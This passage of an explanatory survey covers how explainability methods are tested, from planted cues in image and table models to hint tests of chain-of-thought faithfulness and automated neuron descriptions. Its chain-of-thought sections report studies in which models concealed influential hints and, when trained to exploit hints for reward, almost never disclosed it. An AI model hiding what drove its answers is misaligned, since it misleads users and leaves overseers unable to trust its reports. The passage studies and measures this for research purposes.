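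They tested nine explanation methods, though not every method on every kind of data. Their main score adds up the overlap between the attribution each component received and what it should have received, so a perfect match scores 1. On silhouettes, DeepLIFT (a relative of the gradient map) and Integrated Gradients tied for the best score, 0.380. The best scores on outlines and tables were 0.522 (RISE) and 0.980 (plain gradients), respectively.

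The ranking again depended on the score. On silhouettes, LIME ranked last by overlap (0.293) but first on a score of how well a map separates relevant from irrelevant pixels (0.932, where chance is 0.5). LIME works on patches that separate the bird from the background, so it rarely marked the background, but it divided attribution badly among the bird's parts.

The near-perfect result for gradients on tables is weaker evidence in their favour than it seems, because the ground truth there is the change in output when one feature falls by a single step of 0.01, which is almost what a gradient measures.

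A different question would have had a different winner. The label in these records is 1 when

0.5 · sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 · sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 · sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

For a record with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = x₃ = 0.8, the sum is 0.86. The table shows how far the sum falls when one feature drops by a step or to 0.

| Feature | One step lower | Set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.00006 | 0.50 |
| x₂ | 0.0012 | 0.24 |
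| x₃ | 0.0006 | 0.12 |

Feature x₁ matters least by the first measure but most by the second, and it is the only feature whose removal changes the label. Both columns are exact, so knowing the complete formula is not enough to determine which feature is most important.

### From designed models to ordinary ones

Failure on a designed model is strong evidence against an explanation method. If a method misses a watermark that the network must be using, nobody should rely on it to show that an ordinary network doesn't use watermarks. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, likewise see benchmarks as a good way to rule methods out but only a partial way to validate them.

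Success in these tests carries over less well to ordinary networks. In the experiments on birds with random labels, one cue in one region held all the information. An ordinary husky classifier might combine snow, fur, ears and camera tilt, with each compensating when the others are absent. The FunnyBirds networks also trained on birds with missing parts, which ordinary networks rarely do.

To narrow the gap, Zhou and colleagues suggest that before explaining the real model, developers train a second one on data with a planted cue and check that the explanation method finds it. A hospital worried about scanner tags could plant tags of various sizes in its own X-rays. If the method finds them all, that is fair evidence that it would find a similar tag in the real model, but not that it would find a different kind of cue, such as image sharpness.

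When the original labels are randomised, a planted cue also avoids the problem, common in ordinary networks, of dividing attribution among several useful features. When Zhou and colleagues instead kept 80% of the original labels, the bird itself became useful evidence again, and they note that there is then no standard answer to how much attribution the cue should get. They turned to Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over the orders in which features could be added. SHAP estimates these values.

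For a network that is always right, accuracy is 50% with neither source of evidence, 100% with the cue alone, and at most 80% with the bird alone. If the bird alone gives 80%, the cue adds 50 points when it comes first and 20 when it comes second, for an average of 35. The bird adds 30 or 0, for an average of 15. The cue should therefore get 70% of the attribution, or more if the network makes less use of the bird. Averaging in this way is sensible, but measuring the loss when each source is removed separately would give the cue all of the credit, because removing only the bird does not reduce accuracy.

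### An input with no information about the label

Haufe and colleagues give an example in which even a two-term model seems to have more than one correct explanation. With one sign changed, it is as follows. The label is z, and the inputs are

x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d

where d is unrelated to z. The model computes x₁ − x₂, which always equals z. The second input alone carries no information about the label, but the model needs it to cancel the d in the first. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor.

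Their medical example is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need age to interpret a reading. Let d be the normal pressure for a patient's age and z the excess over it. With invented numbers, a reading of 150 gives z = 10 for a patient with d = 140, but z = 35 for a younger patient with d = 115.

Suppose an explanation of the output for the first patient names x₂, the normal pressure for the patient's age. The grade this explanation receives depends on the standard used to judge it.

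| Standard | Question | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor's judgement | Does this look like evidence of the disease? | Probably wrong |
| Task-based | Does x₂ alone carry information about the label? | Wrong |
| Model-based, one input changed | Does the output change if x₂ changes and x₁ does not? | Correct |
| Model-based, patient changed | Does the output change if d changes, and x₁ with it? | Wrong |

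A doctor who knows that the disease is equally common at all ages may reject the explanation, though one who considers how to interpret a reading might accept it. Haufe and colleagues warn that people may also make the opposite mistake, concluding that a suppressor predicts the disease because they repeatedly see it highlighted.

The two model-based rows give different results for the same model. Replacing the 140 with an average of 125 while leaving the reading at 150 raises the output from 10 to 25, so a deletion test would count x₂ as important. But if the patient's normal pressure really were 125, the reading would be 135 and the output would still be 10. An explanation that named only x₂ would also fail AXE, because patients with the same normal pressure can have any excess.

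Haufe and colleagues adopt a form of the task-based standard, under which a method should give importance to a feature only if that feature is statistically associated with the label. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all break this rule, and deletion tests give them higher scores for doing so. This can mislead people in practice. For example, a regulator who sees that a hiring model gives weight to sex may conclude that the model discriminates, when the weight might instead correct a bias in another input, such as a test score.

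The rule does not suit every purpose. As Haufe and colleagues recognise, a developer who wants to know which inputs the model does not need has to know about x₂. The rule also requires a choice of data. In the husky classifier's training photographs, snow was associated with wolves, so an explanation could name it. In a new collection where both animals stand in snow equally often, snow has no association with the correct label, so the rule would forbid naming it even though it determines the classifier's output.

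### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a set of attributions can tell a user how the output would respond to a change in one feature. Their main theorem concerns methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a blank picture or the training data.
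- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

For the patient with a reading of 150, a baseline of 125 for both inputs gives the reading +25 and the normal pressure −15, which add up to the output of 10.

The theorem also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further off, as neural networks can, and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. Under its assumptions, no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing. Any rule's rates of correct answers for one kind of behaviour and for the alternative add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss already achieves.

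The proof shows that any local behaviour can occur with any attribution. For example, if a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0).

| Model | Attribution | Effect of raising x slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = \|x − 0.5\| | 0 | Output rises |
| f(x) = 0 | 0 | No change |
| f(x) = −\|x − 0.5\| | 0 | Output falls |
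| f(x) = x − 0.5 | 1 | Output rises |

The first three models have the same attribution but respond differently. The first and last are identical for every x above 0.5 but have different attributions. An attribution of 0 therefore doesn't show that the feature has no effect, and a positive one doesn't show that raising the feature raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from attributions close to zero that features had no effect.

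The theorem concerns guarantees across all the models in a flexible class, so it leaves open whether explanation methods work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Gradients and LIME could do better on tabular data. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, no method did much better than chance.

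The attributions in the table are still accurate, since each is exactly the difference between the output at 1 and the output at 0. But they don't show how the output responds to small changes near 1. Plain gradients can show this reliably if the changes are small enough. For a linear model, the attributions would show it too, because the model responds in the same way everywhere.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state the task first, then run the model repeatedly on inputs relevant to it. This is sound advice for someone who already suspects a particular cue, such as snow, but anyone else still needs an explanation, or luck, to find out what to test.

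### When methods disagree

Different methods often explain the same output differently. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues call this the "disagreement problem", citing a paper by Krishna and colleagues that examines it from the practitioner's perspective. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues think it threatens trust in explanations. Haufe and colleagues add that a company could exploit this by choosing whichever explanation suits it.

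Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they can measure different things. In the blood-pressure example, gradients give the two inputs +1 and −1, which describe the response to a small change. Integrated Gradients gives +25 and −15, which describe the difference from a typical patient. The Pattern method relates each input separately to the model's output and gives importance only to the reading, because that is the input that varies with the output across patients. Since these results describe different things, it would make no sense to choose between them by vote or by appearance.

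In other cases, one of the methods is wrong. If two methods are both meant to compute the gradient and give different numbers, at least one is incorrect. To tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, one has to know what each method is meant to measure. Haufe and colleagues complain that this is often not specified. They say that Ribeiro and colleagues never defined which features LIME should highlight, so "important" came to mean whatever the algorithm highlighted.

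Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, doubt that most networks contain a set of attributions for a method to recover. They propose building networks that do. In their design, the network first computes a coefficient π_j for each interpretable feature z_j, such as a pixel, and then forms its output from

a + Σ_j π_j z_j

where a is a constant. The coefficients are then part of the calculation, not an account produced afterwards.

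This shows exactly what the last step did, but how the network computes the coefficients can be as obscure as before. In one version with a badly chosen design, accuracy was high, but the coefficients looked almost random and picked out the relevant shapes little better than chance. A reader could learn almost nothing from the explanation, even though it was exact. Lobet and Chiaromonte therefore also require explanations to be "meaningful", which they test against the region relevant to the task. An accurate map of a classifier that relies on snow would fail that requirement.

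### A stated question or a formal definition

One interpretation of these results is that whether an explanation is correct depends on the question it answers. For the blood-pressure model, "Which features mattered?" has no single answer, but "How would the output change if x₂ rose by 1 and x₁ stayed the same?" has exactly one.

Haufe and colleagues take the stricter view that researchers should find out what users need to know, define it as a formal problem, and only then design and test methods. They argue that without a definition of the problem, a method can't be correct or incorrect, and evaluators fall back on deletion tests or human opinion without knowing what they are measuring.

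The two positions disagree less than they seem to, because Haufe and colleagues expect different purposes to produce different definitions of correctness. They differ mainly over what researchers can do until those definitions exist. The strict view is right that a ranking, such as the claim that SHAP is more faithful than Grad-CAM, means little until someone states the question the explanations should answer, as the FunnyBirds and tabular results show.

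Researchers can already reject some bad explanations without agreeing on one correct definition of attribution. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP define attribution differently, yet both would be wrong if they highlighted features that the model ignores. A map that stays the same when every weight in the network is randomized also fails under any definition that concerns what the network has learned.

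A formal definition can also be precise but address the wrong question. One-step changes in a table are well defined but of little use to a loan applicant who wants to know whether doubling their income would help. Haufe and colleagues accept that no proof can show that a definition captures what users meant, and they recommend checking this with interviews and panels. People are well placed to help, since a doctor can say which question matters for a patient without seeing how the model computed its answer.

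## Explanations written in words

A doctor who wants to know why a language model suggested a diagnosis can ask it, get a reply in ordinary sentences, and ask a follow-up question. But a convincing sentence is much easier to produce than a convincing heat map. Language models learn from human writing, including people's explanations of their own decisions, so they can write a sensible reason for almost any answer, whether or not that reason affected it. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) start from this concern in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, arguing that the models have learned to imitate people explaining human decisions rather than to explain their own.

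These self-explanations are either chains of thought, which are reasoning the model writes before its answer, or post-hoc explanations, which it writes afterwards. An answer can depend on parts of the prompt that are missing from the chain of thought, even though the model's input includes that reasoning when it produces the answer.

### The hint test

Researchers look for such omissions by planting a cue, much as Zhou and colleagues planted watermarks in photographs of birds. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), where they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these features swayed the models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning.

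Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. A researcher repeats the question, adding that a Stanford professor favours B, and the model now answers B. If its explanation argues for B from the facts and leaves out the professor, it has omitted something that made the difference. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines the score as

(questions in F whose explanation names the hint as a reason) / (all questions in F)

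where F is the set of questions on which the model chooses the hinted answer with the hint but not without it. Nobody has to decide whether the explanation sounds right.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to models that write long chains of thought. Its six kinds of hint included an opinion for the model to agree with and information in the question's metadata. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so length isn't a sign of openness. Rewarding the models for correct answers raised the rates modestly before the improvement levelled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

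Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed the answer. The training method and the model family predicted the rate better than size did. Rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to agreement with an opinion (53.9%).

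A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. The keyword search is weak evidence for this, because it also counts passages that mention a hint without giving it as a reason. The gap still matters to anyone who sees only the final answer.

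### What a missing hint means

An explanation that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false, since the facts it cites could also have influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sampled many explanations for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 samples, this happened almost 90% of the time for one small model and one kind of hint, but less than 50% of the time for two other models. The paper concludes that much of the measured unfaithfulness looks like incompleteness.

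This is a fair point about what the models are able to report, but it is less reassuring for a reader, who usually sees one explanation. If each sample had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 samples would mention it 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but a single explanation would omit it 87% of the time.

Randomness also affects the test. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that a language model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input. A model might therefore switch from C to B by chance, and then fail the test for not mentioning a hint that had no effect. Running each version of the question many times would largely solve this.

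Passing the test is also weak evidence. A model that mentions the professor may still misreport everything else behind its answer, and the researcher can't check the rest because they know only the cause they planted. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) objects that researchers have to design each test for a particular task or shortcut. Success with hints also may not carry over to ordinary questions. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

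The test may also become harder to apply. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that more capable models increasingly ignore the planted cues, which leaves few changed answers to examine. With Young's models, however, hints still changed the answer in more than a quarter of the runs that included one.

Some tests need no hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked the reverse. If it argues differently each time, at least one argument probably didn't produce the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead altered the reasoning, for example by inserting mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. The models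 relied heavily on their written reasoning on some tasks and mostly ignored it on others. This test shows whether the reasoning affected the answer, but a model could follow its written reasoning closely and still have written it to suit the professor.

### Predicting answers to related questions

Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations lead people to correct expectations about its other answers. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. Anyone who believes this explanation will expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said that it is not. Each sentence of the explanation was reasonable, but together they misled readers about how the model would answer.

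To measure this, a language model first writes up to ten related questions for each explanation. Three people then judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each question, and the researchers discard those for which it does not. Finally, the original model answers the remaining questions. The measure is

precision = (1/|C|) · Σ [h(x′) = f(x′)], summed over the questions x′ in C

where C is the set of remaining questions, h(x′) is the answer that people infer from the explanation, f(x′) is the model's real answer, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Using new questions also guards against leakage.

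On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Chains of thought did no better overall than post-hoc explanations. As a check, Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had not given. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect a bad explanation.

Other people rated how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and coherent. Among four explanations of the same question, plausibility and precision correlated at 0.012. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so the raters were not answering at random. Each precision score is based on only about six questions, so noise could hide a modest link between plausibility and precision, but probably not a strong one. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to win human approval may not make their explanations more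 precise.

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret because the study did not measure how well people would have predicted the answers without the explanations.

### Evidence that self-explanations help

Mayne and colleagues added that comparison and reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave 18 models descriptions of real cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar case from the same data, differing in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

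normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the normalised gain is 10/30, or 33%.

Explanations improved the accuracy of predictions for all 18 models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The result held when Mayne and colleagues changed the predictors, the prompts and the permitted distance between cases. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. For one model with a gain of 36%, even perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would have given a gain of only 78%.

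They next replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | With its own explanations | With another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

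Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanations always helped more than the other family's, which suggests that they contain information other models lack. The differences are too large to be chance. But the other family's explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, although those models had no access to the computation being explained. Either the models share most of their reasons, or any sensible argument for the answer helps a predictor nearly as much. Only the remaining 5% to 12% of the benefit is evidence that a model reports on itself.

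Even that remainder is disputed. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own or each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the researchers found no sign of private self-knowledge. The two studies used different models and tasks, and neither result rules out the other.

Even when explanations help on average, individual ones can be bad. In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The principle is respectable, but the model's answer to this one further question showed that it didn't apply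 it.

The predictors in that study were language models, and people may benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to 700 follow-up questions. Explanations made them much more confident but at most slightly more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that did not affect GPT-4's answer.

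A model can also explain its decision by editing the input in a way that it claims would change the decision. Researchers can test this claim by running the model on the edited input. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often made edits that changed their decisions, and that these edits increasingly targeted the evidence people would mark. In this respect, plausibility and faithfulness improved together as models got larger. But prompting the models to build their edits around a rationale made the edits more human-like and less faithful.

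### Describing neurons

Researchers also use one language model to describe the parts of another. A neuron is a single unit of a network, and its activation is the number it produces at each word of a text. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 passages marked with a neuron's activations, and it wrote a short description, such as "days of the week". It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation at each word of some passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

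This procedure, called simulation, is sounder than asking people whether they like a description, because it tests the description against the neuron's recorded activations. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that most descriptions of the 307,200 neurons scored poorly, while over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. It also warned that the descriptions capture a correlation between the text and the neuron's activations, and could fail on unusual text.

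In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing things that each description covered, and the neuron became active in 64% of cases. A neuron described as responding to days of the week, for instance, failed to respond to "Thursday" in one sentence. They also collected text that activated the neuron and found that the description covered it in 50% of cases.

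The high scores were possible because simulation used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the description would almost always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

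Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the neurons as the descriptions suggest. The model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. On most such tasks, replacing the activations of neurons selected using GPT-4's descriptions changed the answer about as often as doing so for randomly selected neurons. Selecting neurons directly by their activations worked far better, so some neurons did affect the answer, but selecting by description missed them. They found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer.

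A description of when a neuron is active can be accurate without explaining any of the model's outputs, because the neuron may not affect them.

### Features from random networks

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now describe features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a short list of active features, out of many thousands of possible ones. Simulating activations for so many features takes a lot of compute. In a test that needs less, a language model receives a feature's description and a passage with certain words marked, and classifies whether the marked words fit the description.

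In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied to this test the same kind of check that Guided Backpropagation had failed. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting networks, and had a language model describe and score 100 features from each. Random networks scored lower than trained ones in small models, but their scores overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. As a control, they gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

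The descriptions of the random networks' features can be accurate. Even a network with random weights treats the same word in much the same way each time, so a feature can respond reliably to "cat", and "the word 'cat'" then describes it exactly. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, whereas those of the trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. A high average score therefore shows that the features are easy to describe, but not that the network learned them.

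Researchers still use such scores as evidence that a network is interpretable. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model described 100 neurons and then sorted 20 new examples for each into active and silent. It was right 86.6% of the time for the paper's new design and 60.5% for an ordinary network that predicted text equally well. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The comparison is reasonable, and the gap is large. Testing a version of the new design with random weights would show how much of the gap comes from training. Using near misses as silent examples, such as "2001" for the neuron that responds only to "2000", would show whether the descriptions are precise.

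Karvonen and colleagues tested whether descriptions of a model's internals help explain its behaviour. A language model read a transcript from another model and predicted whether a given change to the prompt would alter what that model did. It could also consult descriptions of active features or the output of two other tools that put activations into words. None of the three improved its predictions. The outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool's output included a causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. Earlier studies had found such tools useful on models with deliberately implanted habits, so the failure may be specific to ordinary behaviour, where the cause is already visible in the prompt.

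### Language models as judges

Many of these studies use a language model as the judge. Like PASTA's automatic score, such a judge can't tell a correct explanation from a false one that reads the same, because it reads the same text a person would. If two hiring models both write that an applicant lacks experience, but one of them relied on the applicant's name, changing the name and running both models again would show which one did.

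Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implies roughly as well as people agreed with each other. GPT-4 is therefore a fair substitute for people when the aim is to find out what readers will infer, but this agreement doesn't give it information that readers lack. The agreement also depends on the task. In the study with 28 volunteers, the language-model judge matched their yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time.

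Judges can disagree even on the apparently simple question of whether an explanation acknowledges a hint. Young reports that three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that invited agreement with an opinion, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance.

How much an explanation helps also depends on the judge. In the study with volunteers, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15, because the stronger one already predicted better. Karvonen and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they trained models to explain their own behaviour in writing. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Testing the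 explanations only on a weak judge would therefore have made the training look successful.

It is safer to use language models to propose explanations and experiments to test them. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model investigate why Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 attempts. The investigating model proposed that the names "max" and "min" might be the cause, changed them to "a" and "b", and ran Gemma again. Gemma then made the mistake in one of 30 attempts. Karvonen and colleagues rely on these counts rather than the investigating model's written conclusions, which they describe as often compelling but probably partly wrong or incomplete in many cases.
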